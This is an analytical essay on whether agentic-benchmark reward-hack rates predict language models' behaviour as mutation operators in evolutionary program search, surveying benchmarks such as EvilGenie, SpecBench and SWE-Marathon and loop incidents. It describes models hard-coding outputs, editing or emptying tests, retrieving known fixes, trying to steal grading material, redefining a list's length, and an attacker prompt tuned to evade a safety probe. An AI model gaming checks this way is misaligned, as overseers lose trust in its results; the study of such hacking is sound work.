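# Whether agentic-benchmark hack rates predict how language models behave as mutation operators in evolutionary program search

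## What is a mutation operator, and what would a hack rate have to predict?

Evolutionary program search improves a computer program by repeated change and selection. Software keeps a store of programs with their scores, picks one, makes a changed version, scores it, adds it to the store and repeats. The changes were largely random in older forms of the method, but in newer systems a large language model writes them. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) calls a model in that role a mutation operator, after the step in evolutionary computation that alters a candidate solution.

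The same models also work as coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Some benchmarks record how often an agent cheats on its tests, and the question here is whether that rate predicts the model's behaviour as a mutation operator. The answer matters, for example, to users of Google's commercial AlphaEvolve service who don't name a model and so get the default. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, that default changes from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon on October 26, 2026. These users may have only published tests of the new model to judge it by, and if cheating rates from agent tests don't predict its behaviour as a mutation operator, only a test of the whole search system will show it.

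### One turn of the loop

Several later systems follow the design of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and OpenEvolve is an unofficial open-source version of AlphaEvolve. To start a run, the user supplies an initial program and an evaluator. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the evaluator in *AlphaEvolve* as a function that takes a solution and returns one or more numbers for the system to maximise. If the aim is a large graph with a given property, the function runs the evolved code to build a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. The model may change only the passages enclosed by comment markers in the initial program.

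At the start of each turn, the search picks a parent program from the database, along with a few other stored programs as inspiration. The designer decides how much weight to give high scores. One rule from Lange and colleagues ranks the programs from best to worst and picks the program at rank r with probability proportional to r^(−α). With three programs and α = 1, the best becomes the parent about 55% of the time, the next 27% and the last 18%. Setting α to 0 makes all programs equally likely, and a very large α almost always picks the best. Another of their rules lowers the chances of programs that already have many offspring.

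The harness (the software around the model) then builds a prompt. Novikov and colleagues print an abbreviated example for an image classifier. It opens with a role ("Act as an expert software developer") and a general instruction to improve the codebase. It then shows an earlier program with its scores, including an accuracy of 0.796, followed by the current program, with an accuracy of 0.862. After the programs, it gives rules for formatting the answer and a reminder to keep the changes consistent with one another. The last two sentences state the task, which is to suggest a new idea to improve the code and to write each change in the prescribed format.

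OpenEvolve's prompts are similar. In a sample configuration from its documentation, the prompt includes three of the best programs, two more for diversity, and feedback from earlier executions, such as warnings and error messages.

The model answers once. In the image-classifier example, it writes a short paragraph of reasoning, attributing the problem to the network's shallowness, and then a diff. Each block of the diff quotes a passage of the current program and gives its replacement. One edit increases the network from three residual blocks to six, and another changes the optimiser. The model does not run the code, and the call ends before the code is scored. If the change scores well, the new program and its score may appear in the prompt for a later, fresh call.

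The harness applies the diff to the parent and passes the resulting program, called the proposal, to the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can evaluate programs in stages, so that a program meets the harder test cases only after it has done well on the easier ones. A separate model can also grade qualities that are hard to write into the main evaluation function, such as simplicity. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three open-source frameworks in *Let the Barbarians In* and noted that ShinkaEvolve uses only correct programs for further evolution, while OpenEvolve has no correctness gate. A wrong program with a high score can therefore become a parent in OpenEvolve unless the user's own evaluator marks it down.

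Scored programs go into the database, which in AlphaEvolve draws on two older ideas. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features such as code length and keeps the best program in each cell. The island model lets several populations evolve side by side, with good programs occasionally migrating between them. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) explain in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that islands are used because a single population tends to settle too early around the first high scorer and leave other regions unexplored.

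### A coding agent on a benchmark task

Suppose a benchmark task is to repair a fault in a code repository so that a set of tests passes. The harness gives the model a description of the fault and some tools. The model lists the files, opens a few, runs the tests, reads the error, edits a file and runs the tests again. It stops when it reports that it has finished or when the budget runs out. Ishibashi and colleagues distinguish coding agents from single model calls by this combination of reading, editing, testing and debugging within one session.

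The session matters for hacking because it lets an agent respond to its own failures. If an honest repair has failed three times, for example, the agent has those failures in its context and can try something else. A mutation operator gets one answer per call and sees at most a summary of how earlier programs performed.

| | Model call in an evolutionary loop | Agent run on a benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
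| Input | Parent program, other programs, scores, some description of the problem | Task description, then whatever the model looks up |
| Actions before the answer | None beyond writing text | Reading files, running commands, editing, testing |
| Output | A diff or a rewritten program | A changed repository and a record of the steps |
| Feedback | Scores enter the prompts of later calls | Test results arrive during the run |
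| Route to the tests | Only through the proposal's code, when the evaluator runs it | Often direct, if test files lie in the workspace |
| Attempts | Typically a hundred to several thousand calls on one problem | One run, or a few, per task |
| Afterwards | The proposal may become a parent | The run ends with its score |
| Usual unit for counting hacks | The proposal | The run or the task |

A mutation operator cannot open a test file, but the code it writes does run, sometimes close to the evaluator, which qualifies the row on the route to the tests. Google Cloud advises users of its service to inspect every proposal before running it and to reject code that calls functions such as *exec* or *setattr*, which can run arbitrary text as code or alter other objects. How much the model can learn about the surrounding code also varies. In the same service, the prompt by default contains only the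 passage the model can change, and the user has to choose to include the rest.

Tools and selection can also vary separately, although the table pairs them. Ishibashi and colleagues built Vesper, a framework in which the mutation operator is a coding agent that works in its own copy of a repository, queries the database of past attempts and runs evaluations before it submits a candidate. OpenEvolve now accepts two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, as the source of its model calls. "The model as mutation operator" can therefore refer to models with different tools and permissions, and a hack rate from Vesper is not a hack rate for a model that can only return code. Below, "mutation operator" means a model without tools unless stated otherwise.

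### How bare is the prompt, and what does "many samples" mean?

An agent receives a task with a story around it, and a mutation operator sometimes does too. The image-classifier prompt seems to give the operator only code and a score, but other loop prompts give it more context.

Google's service requires a problem description of up to 5,000 characters, which it inserts into the prompts, and users can add reference material. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* recommends including the constraints, the reasons for them and explicit instructions on what not to do. One of OpenEvolve's sample system messages, for a program that runs attention on Apple graphics chips, names the hardware, sets a goal of 5–15% better performance and forbids changes to the function's signature or the algorithm's correctness. For the matrix-multiplication search in AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues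 asked in plain language for solutions close to whole numbers, since the evaluator would round them. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to build large binary matrices that avoid a forbidden pattern. They saw some candidates rely too heavily on random search, and explicitly discouraged changes that reduced the method to random search alone.

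Some task descriptions are very short. The sample request in Google's own reference uses four words to ask for a named function to be optimised. The amount of task description therefore varies, and it differs as much between two runs of the same framework as between a loop and a benchmark. A comparison that reports the model and the framework but not the prompt omits a variable.

The "many samples" in an evolutionary search are generally responses to different prompts. In AlphaEvolve's pseudocode, each pass picks a parent, builds a prompt and asks for one diff. The next pass generally has a different parent, different companion programs and newer scores. The standard wording of the prompt can change too. OpenEvolve can choose among alternative phrasings at random, and Google Cloud automatically varies the core instructions to stop the model from repeating itself. Cheng and colleagues count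 about one model call per iteration for the mutation itself in all three frameworks they tested.

ShinkaEvolve comes closest to sampling a model several times with the same prompt. If a proposed change touches protected code or does not apply cleanly, the system queries the model again, but it adds feedback about the error, so the prompt changes. It also compares the proposal's embedding with those of programs already on the island. If the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, another model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system can reject it. This resampling is meant to produce valid and novel programs, and it does not estimate how often the model would cheat on a fixed prompt.

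The number of model samples in a run also depends on the system. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions, and Novikov and colleagues say that thousands suffice for AlphaEvolve. Lange and colleagues report a record circle packing after 150. Cheng and colleagues capped their runs at 100 iterations, which is also the default in Google's service, though the service allows up to 100,000 programs. A hack that occurs once in a thousand proposals will usually be absent from a run of 100 but will almost certainly appear in a run of 100,000.

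Many loops use more than one model. AlphaEvolve mixed Gemini 2.0 Flash for volume with Gemini 2.0 Pro for quality. Bhan and colleagues drew the model at random for each call, at first 60% Gemini 2.0 Flash and 40% Claude Sonnet 3.7, and later replaced Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.6. ShinkaEvolve shifts its calls towards whichever model has recently produced the largest score improvements. If those improvements are hacks that the evaluator accepts, this rule will send more calls to the model that hacks. The share of hacked programs in a run with several models is a rate for the mixture, and finding the rate for one model requires a log of which model wrote each proposal.

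### Reward hacks and hack rates

A reward hack is code or behavior that earns a high score without doing what the task's author wanted. Ishibashi and colleagues describe two forms in evolved programs: hard-coding the expected outputs and exploiting boundary conditions of the scoring function. In an agent run, the hack may instead be an action, such as editing the test file.

The definition deliberately leaves out the model's aims. If an evaluator rewards short files and the model deletes the comments, the score rises but the code gets no simpler, whatever the model intended. The author also often leaves some requirements unwritten. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent months finding the hidden constraints that would steer the system towards valid solutions. During those months, some high-scoring programs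 may have broken rules that nobody had yet stated. Such programs count as reward hacks here, but they are weak evidence about the honesty of the model that wrote them.

A hack rate is the share of runs, tasks or proposals that contain a reward hack, and without its unit the number means nothing. An agent that cheats at one step out of fifty has a hacked run, so the rate per run is much higher than the rate per step. In a loop the useful quantity is the per-proposal hack rate: the probability that a single proposal contains a reward hack that the evaluator accepts. For a model m, a prompt x and an evaluator e, write this probability as p(m, x, e). Because the prompt changes from call to call, a run of n proposals has an average rate

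(1/n) · [p(m, x₁, e) + p(m, x₂, e) + … + p(m, xₙ, e)],

where the later prompts depend on the programs that the earlier calls produced and the selection rule kept.

The hack rate depends on the evaluator e, so a stricter evaluator lowers the rate without any change in the model. It also depends on the prompts x, so a hacked parent program that keeps reappearing in them can raise the rate late in a run. A benchmark hack rate depends on the benchmark's tasks and tests in the same way, but publishers normally report it as a property of the model alone.

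### Ordering, level and kind

A benchmark hack rate could predict a model's behavior in evolutionary search in several senses, and the evidence may support one but not another. For example, two hypothetical models, A and B, might hack in 20% and 5% of benchmark runs.

The weakest useful claim is that if A hacks more than B on the benchmark, A will also hack more as a mutation operator. If 0.4% of A's proposals in the loop are hacks and 0.1% of B's are, the ordering has held, and someone who used the benchmark to choose between the two models would have chosen well. With more models, the natural measure is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models in the two settings and ignores the size of the rates.

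A claim about level is stronger because it would let someone calculate the loop's hack rate from the benchmark's. In the invented figures, each loop rate is a fiftieth of the benchmark rate, but a third model, another evaluator or a longer prompt might change that factor. A benchmark run contains many steps and a proposal contains one answer, so even a perfectly stable model's benchmark rate would have to be converted into a rate per proposal, and working out that conversion would require data from loops. Level matters most to someone who has to decide how many proposals to inspect by hand.

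Kind refers to which hacks appear, and this is partly clear in advance. A model without a file editor cannot delete a test, so that benchmark hack has no direct counterpart in the loop. Writing expected outputs into the code needs no tools and could occur in both settings, provided the model can learn or guess the outputs. Some loop hacks also have no obvious counterpart on the agent side. In many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches, the proposal is itself a search program with a time budget, such as 1,000 seconds, and that program may find by chance a flaw in the scoring function that the model never considered.

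### Disposition or affordance

Two accounts of why models hack lead to different expectations. On the disposition account, training gives models a tendency to pursue the score. A model rewarded for passing automatic tests may have learned to pass them by any means, and would carry that habit into a setting with no shell and no test files. On the affordance account, models hack when the setting makes it possible and the prompt makes it attractive, through conditions such as an editable test file, a task too hard to do honestly, or an instruction to raise the score. Removing these conditions would then remove most of the hacking.

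Few people would hold either in pure form, and it helps to see how they combine. Express the chance of a hack as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and split it into parts:

log-odds of a hack = a(model) + b(setting) + c(model, setting).

The first term, a, is the model's disposition, the second, b, is the setting's effect on every model, and the third, c, is the effect specific to one model in one setting. A large b alone does not change the benchmark's ordering. If removing tools lowers every model's log-odds of hacking by the same amount, A hacks less often than before but still more often than B. The ordering breaks when c is large compared with the differences in a, for instance when nearly all of A's hacks on the benchmark were edits to test files and nearly all of B's were hard-coded outputs.

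The disposition account predicts that models will keep the same order by hack rate when they move from agent to mutation operator, but that their hacks will shift towards those that code alone can carry out. It also predicts that rewording the prompt will change hack rates less than switching models will. The affordance account predicts that hack rates will fall steeply when models can only return code, and that the gaps between models will be small or unstable. It also predicts that one model's hack rate will vary more between evaluators than two models' rates will differ on the same evaluator.

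A model's ability complicates both. A hack counts only if the evaluator accepts it, and finding a flaw in an evaluator from a few programs and their scores takes different skills from finding a test file with a directory listing. A model with a strong tendency to cheat could therefore have a lower per-proposal hack rate than a more capable model with a milder tendency, because more of its attempts fail.

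Other hacks occur without any model aiming for them, as when a search program runs into a rounding error. The disposition account does not explain these. If they make up most of what goes wrong in evolutionary loops, an agentic benchmark could measure a real and stable trait of the model and still predict the loop's behavior poorly.

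## What do agentic benchmarks count as a hack, and do they agree on which models hack?

If an agentic benchmark measures something stable about a model, a second agentic benchmark should give similar results for that model. Matching another benchmark is an easier test than predicting the model's behavior in an evolutionary loop, because both benchmarks give the model tools, a workspace and many steps. However, the benchmarks count different things as hacks, which explains some of their disagreements.

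### A gap between two test suites

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 systems-programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two test suites. The agent can run the visible suite, which checks features one at a time. The held-out suite combines the same features. For an SQL database, the visible tests check SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY separately, and a held-out query may need all of them at once. The measure is

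gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

A program that passes every visible test and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. The gap is measured for each program, with no cut-off above which a program counts as hacked, so it isn't a hack rate in the usual sense.

Very different programs can have large gaps between their visible and held-out test scores. On the C compiler task, one Codex run put the visible test programs through the machine's existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up the answers in that table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. On the database task, another program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because it handled each SQL feature in separate code, with no shared record of the columns a join had produced. Zhao and colleagues do not consider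 the database program a deliberate hack. They report that deliberate exploits are rare and that failures to combine features account for much more of the gap.

SpecBench's definition includes both programs, as does the one used here, since both score well without doing what the task's author wanted. But a benchmark dominated by failures like the database's mostly measures unfinished work. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite rather than SpecBench's. In a side experiment, that compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. A gap of that size can therefore appear without any attempt to satisfy SpecBench's visible tests.

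### Judges, edited files and held-out cases

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The agent gets ten minutes in a folder that holds the problem, a solution file, a test script and most of the test cases, and it can edit any of these. The benchmark holds back the rest of the cases, 30% of each problem's total up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agent.

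Three checks flag possible hacks: whether a solution passes the visible test cases but fails a held-out one, whether the agent edited the test files, and whether a language model that reads the final code judges it to be a hack. In the runs with commercial agents, a human then reviewed the flagged cases. The hack rate is the share of problems on which the agent hacked.

Nine of the problems are ambiguous because their tests accept only one of several correct answers or contain mistakes. Some of these problems are almost impossible to pass without hard-coding the expected output or changing the tests. On these nine, GPT-5 in Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code three times and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI twice. On the other 145, GPT-5 hard-coded answers once and Sonnet 4 three times, while Gemini never did but modified the test script once.

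Gabor and colleagues keep a separate category for heuristic solutions, such as code that computes the answer for small inputs but returns a fixed answer for large ones. Sonnet 4 wrote these for 20.7% of the unambiguous problems and GPT-5 for 0.7%. The judge model labelled 4.5% of Sonnet 4's runs as hacks in the strict sense, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included.

Detectors also differ in which hacks they miss. Three of Sonnet 4's heuristic solutions passed every held-out case, so a measure like SpecBench's would have given them a gap of zero. Some of its hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests. The detector in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, built for the code-optimisation benchmark GSO, would have missed those because it examines only patches that have passed the correctness and performance tests.

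### Attempts that earn nothing

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, ran 13 combinations of agent and model five times on each of 20 tasks, for a total of 1,300 trials. The tasks take hours and include rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in another programming language. A judge model read the full record of each trial and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more means the agent did something resembling an exploit, such as probing the verifier. A score of 0.85 or more means the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass.

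| Model | Trials | Trials with an attempt | Trials with a submitted bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
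| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Some models' rankings depend on whether attempted exploits count as hacks or only submitted ones do. Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 attempted exploits about equally often, but Kimi submitted them more than five times as often as Opus.

None of the 132 submitted bypasses earned any reward, though some were elaborate and several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more. In one trial of the Kubernetes task, which requires at least 3,000 passing tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded after about 25 steps that doing the work honestly was infeasible. The verifier restores the original test files before running them, so the agent wrote a build script that would run after the restoration, empty the tests and insert 3,005 dummy ones. An integrity check caught this bypass.

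This result is hard to use for predicting behavior in an evolutionary loop. The per-proposal hack rate counts only hacks that the evaluator accepts, and by that measure all nine models in SWE-Marathon score zero. They differ only in their failed attempts. In a loop, a failed hack would usually score poorly and be discarded, so ranking models by attempted hacks is informative there only if the loop's evaluator is easier to fool and the models that attempt more hacks are also the ones that fool it. Desai and colleagues also treat their rates as lower bounds, since the audit cannot detect a solution that overfits the visible tests without leaving a trace in the record. A mutation operator could overfit in this way without tools.

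### Looking up the answer

Some benchmarks take their tasks from bugs that programmers fixed years ago in public repositories, so an agent can search for the fix. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports tests of this by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own Composer models. Cursor ran the same models twice, once normally and once with the repository's history removed and network access blocked except for package downloads. The drop in score between the two runs is the measure of hacking.

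An auditing model also read 731 runs by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. With lookups blocked, the model's score fell by only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, apparently because it could solve most of those bugs anyway. The score drop measures how much the model gained from the shortcut, which the hack rate doesn't show because it only counts how often the model took it.

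It is also debatable whether looking up a fix is a hack. The US standards agency NIST defines cheating on evaluations by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the prompt forbids or the model understood, so a retrieved fix counts. But programmers often search for earlier solutions. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe an agent that searched for similar problems during a graphics task and found a program on its author's website. The program had inspired the task, but the task was not a direct copy of it, and Adams and colleagues do not dismiss the search outright as cheating. A model that searches widely because nobody told it not to may have no particular tendency to fool an evaluator, and a mutation operator without tools cannot search at all.

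### The orderings side by side

The benchmarks share few models, but several tested both an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. Zhao and colleagues also include an earlier study in which an agent edited code for 100 steps while a tree search selected versions by a public score. They counted a hack when the public score improved and a private one did not. On 43 graphics-chip programs from Kernel-Bench, the public score was the program's speed in isolation, and the private score was the speed of a full training job that used it. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, which asks for good heuristics in areas such as scheduling and packing, the public score used a few test instances and the private score used the full set.

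| Measure | OpenAI model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues, share of 145 unambiguous problems with hard-coded answers | GPT-5: 0.7% | Sonnet 4: 2.1% |
| Gabor and colleagues, share of 9 ambiguous problems with hard-coded answers | GPT-5: 44.4% | Sonnet 4: 33.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, hacking rate on Kernel-Bench | GPT-5.1-Codex: 70.5% | Opus 4.5: 84.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, hacking rate on ALE-Bench | GPT-5.1-Codex: 55.7% | Opus 4.5: 33.3% |
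| Desai and colleagues, trials with a submitted bypass | GPT-5.5: 26.0% | Opus 4.8: 1.0% |
| Jain, points lost on SWE-bench Multilingual at extra-high effort | GPT-5.5: 3.4 | Opus 4.8: 8.2 |

Each pair of models appears in two rows, and their order reverses between them. In the Kernel-Bench and ALE-Bench study, Gemini 3 Pro ranked between the other two models on both sets of tasks, so the order of all three reversed. Even on Kernel-Bench alone, the order depends on the measure, since Opus 4.5 hacked most often but GPT-5.1-Codex had the largest average difference between public and private improvement.

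Claude Opus 4.6's results differ widely between benchmarks. In *SpecBench*, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three search strategies. On Cursor's two benchmarks, the same model lost less than one point when lookups became impossible. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a report by the evaluator METR that Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark of software reconstruction. Its methods included elaborate attempts to steal the grading material from the testing software. Someone who had only Cursor's figures would rank Opus 4.6 among the most honest models available and could miss the need for close supervision that METR's figures suggest.

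Planted shortcuts can raise hack rates for whole groups of models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) puts exploitable shortcuts into synthetic machine-learning tasks, and a judge found hacking in 57.1% of runs across seven agents. By contrast, in one word-game setup from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), two of five models never hacked.

### Do more capable models hack more?

The benchmarks don't show a common trend between capability and hacking, so knowing only how capable a new model is gives a user little help in predicting how often it will hack. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and held-out test results in models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones failed more of the held-out tests. Most of the gap comes from features that do not work together, so the trend could arise because stronger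 models write more complete programs. It is little evidence that they would cheat less when they had the chance.

Gabor and colleagues saw hacking decline with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, on both ambiguous and unambiguous problems. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the clear outlier on unambiguous problems, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than it did on ambiguous ones. Across all developers, they found no significant trend over time. They warn that a better model fails less often on a fixed set of problems and so has fewer occasions to hack, but may still hack on harder problems. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of multi-step tasks with tools, supports that warning. According to Rogero, Thaman found that models that do not hack on standard tasks may do so again on harder variants.

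In Cursor's tests, hacking increased with newer Claude models. At maximum effort, Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.7 lost 4.3 and Opus 4.8 lost 9.1. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no such rise. SWE-Marathon shows no simple trend, since the models with the fewest submitted bypasses include both Claude Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M2.7, one of the cheapest models tested.

These trends can all be true because a more capable model builds a sounder database, which shrinks its SpecBench gap, and is also better at finding an old fix on the web, which increases its loss in Cursor's test. A mutation operator's work is closer to writing the database than to searching the web, but neither benchmark separately measures how well a model finds a flaw in an evaluator after seeing a few scored programs.

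### Developers' and evaluators' own figures

Developers sometimes include hack rates in the system cards they publish with new models. Gabor and colleagues compared their EvilGenie results with the rates in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's private set of coding tasks, Sonnet 4 failed the held-out tests 5% of the time, and Anthropic's classifier flagged 14% of its runs. In EvilGenie, 4.2% of Sonnet 4's submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, although a third of those were honest mistakes. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported 1% with both methods, and Gabor and colleagues found 0%.

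This is the best agreement in the evidence, and it comes from similar tasks, similar detectors and two models from one developer. It is unclear whether Anthropic's hack rate is a share of all tasks or only of those where the model passed the visible tests. Counting only the latter would raise EvilGenie's rate from 4.2% to 8.7%. Anthropic has not released the tasks or tested other companies' models on them, so users cannot rely on the card to choose between Claude and Gemini, for example.

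METR's evaluation of GPT-5 found hacks in 18 of 789 samples, or 2.3%, compared with 0.7% on EvilGenie's unambiguous problems. Rogero reports that METR saw more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, than from any other public model on the same harness. That fits GPT-5.5's high position in SWE-Marathon but not its small losses in Cursor's tests. The newest Gemini model in these comparisons is Gemini 3.5 Flash, so AlphaEvolve users about to move to Gemini 4 Argon won't find it there.

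### What disagreement implies for a more distant setting

Suppose that two benchmarks, A and B, and an evolutionary loop, L, each give a hack rate for the same set of models. Write r(A,B) for the correlation between the two benchmarks across models, and r(A,L) and r(B,L) for each benchmark's correlation with the loop. The three correlations limit one another:

r(A,B) ≥ r(A,L) · r(B,L) − √[(1 − r(A,L)²) · (1 − r(B,L)²)].

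If both benchmarks' hack rates correlated at 0.9 with model behavior in the loop, their correlation with each other would have to be at least 0.62. If they were uncorrelated with each other, their correlations with loop behavior could not both exceed 0.71. So two benchmarks that rank models very differently cannot both be excellent predictors. One of them still could be, but a user would need data from loops to know which.

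The stronger conclusion, that neither benchmark predicts well, also requires assuming that each benchmark has nothing in common with the loop except the disposition that both benchmarks measure. If they measure it equally well, neither benchmark's correlation with the loop can exceed the square root of r(A,B), the correlation between the benchmarks. For example, if r(A,B) were 0.25, the limit would be 0.5. The assumption is plausible for hacks that need a shell or a network, which the loop lacks. It could fail for a benchmark made up of hard-coding opportunities, because those resemble the loop more than they resemble Cursor's lookups. The published results for SWE-Marathon and Cursor's tests have only three models in common, too few to estimate r(A,B).

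### Is the disagreement only noise and definitions?

The benchmarks might disagree because their measurements are noisy, even if the models behave consistently. Some of the reversals do look like noise. On EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 differ by one problem out of nine. In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.8 lost 5.2, 4.0, 3.8, 8.2 and 9.1 points as its effort setting went from low to maximum, so a difference of about one point means little. At high effort, Opus 4.8 lost only 1.2 points more than GPT-5.5, and the difference between them is clear only at extra-high effort.

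Noise does not explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models on SWE-Marathon. GPT-5.5 submitted 52 bypasses in 200 trials, a rate of 26%, while Opus 4.7 submitted one. If the trials were independent, the standard error on GPT-5.5's rate would be about 3 points. They were not fully independent, because each task appears several times and submitted bypasses occurred on only 10 of the 20 tasks. A different selection of tasks might therefore change the rates a good deal, but it would have to be very different to close the gap between these two models.

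Differing definitions of a hack explain the reversals between benchmarks better than a lack of dispositions in the models does. The agreement on Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 suggests that similar tests of similar tasks can detect a real difference between models. Training can produce such differences. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares sibling models to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and Zhao and colleagues summarise the result as a rise in exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9%.

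Kernel-Bench and ALE-Bench ranked Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex in opposite orders by hack rate, in a study that used one agent, one search procedure and one formal definition of a hack. On Kernel-Bench, the models differed by 13.5 points, and the spread was small by comparison. On ALE-Bench, which had ten problems, they differed by 22 points, but the stated uncertainty for Opus 4.5 alone was 13 points, so the reversal is only suggestive. The shared definition also counts different kinds of behavior as hacks. A kernel that runs faster alone but does not speed up training may be honest work that turned out not to matter, whereas a heuristic that improves only on the public instances has overfitted to them.

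The harness can also affect how much a model hacks. In a subset of SWE-Marathon's failed trials, Desai and colleagues attributed 24% of GPT-5.5's failures to hacking when it ran in Codex and 57% when it ran in Terminus 2, an open-source harness. These are shares of failures, not hack rates. But Gabor and colleagues found similar hack rates for GPT-5 in Codex and in a plain open-source harness.

If definitions cause most of the disagreement, a user who wants to predict how a model will behave in a search loop still has to find a benchmark that counts the kinds of hack the loop's evaluator could accept. For a model that can only return code, the count should exclude retrieved fixes and edited test files but include hard-coded answers and overfitting. Most published totals combine these types. EvilGenie separates them for commercial agents, but it reports only four hard-coded solutions on the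 145 unambiguous problems, three by Sonnet 4 and one by GPT-5, which is too few to rank the models.

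## What do hacks in evolutionary loops look like, and are they the model's doing?

Researchers who run evolutionary loops have mostly described reward hacks as individual incidents. A score looked too good, someone read the program that earned it, and the team fixed the evaluator. The researchers rarely report how many proposals were hacks, so their results usually can't be compared with benchmark hack rates. They do include or describe the code, which helps show whether a loop produces hacks only when the model tends to cheat.

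### What the evaluators failed to check

One of the 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, who together ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments, found that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. The hack did not require changing the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify. A Python program can define its own variant of the built-in list and set the length it reports. If an evaluator measures a construction by the length of the returned object, the proposal's own code determines the measurement, so a list of 10 points could count as 1,000.

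The researchers don't say what the task or the repair was. They mention a related trick in which programs scored highly by returning an unexpected type of object. They also call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments.

A missing answer caused the trouble in a Google DeepMind project. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used AlphaEvolve to search for better probe designs and to improve the prompt of an attacker model, which rewrites harmful requests so that they get past the monitor and still obtain a harmful answer.

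The reward hack arose in the work on the attacker, where early runs of AlphaEvolve sometimes favoured extremely long attacks that crashed the servers running the target model. These attacks scored well because the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. Kramár and colleagues mitigated the problem by changing the metric to count a missing response as a failure. The optimised prompt raised the success rate of a single attack from 20% to 26%.

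Their search over about 2,500 probe designs had a problem with noise instead. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, so a lucky start can inflate its score without any hack in its code. The team believes that lucky starts caused a large early drop in error, and they reduced the effect by training each design several times.

Cheng and colleagues met reward hacks in four of their ten systems problems, including two in which the model rewrote whole files. The load-balancing problem concerns mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Busy experts need copies on several graphics processors (GPUs), and the evolved program decides how many copies each expert gets and where they go. The evaluator, a simulator of 168 lines, gives half the score for the program's speed and half for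 load balance, which is

balance = average tokens per GPU ÷ tokens on the busiest GPU.

If four GPUs handle 100, 100, 100 and 300 tokens, their average load is 150 and their maximum is 300, so their balance is 150 ÷ 300, or 0.5. One proposal achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The remaining 3% are presumably easy to spread evenly, but a model served this way would lack most of its experts. Cheng and colleagues fixed the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

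In the multi-agent problem, each candidate was a team of cooperating language-model agents that had to develop software. Some candidates bypassed one stage of the evaluation pipeline and scored well without performing the full task. Cheng and colleagues don't say which stage was bypassed or identify a specific fix, so this case shows that such hacks happen but tells us little about how they happen.

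### A cache policy that discards nothing

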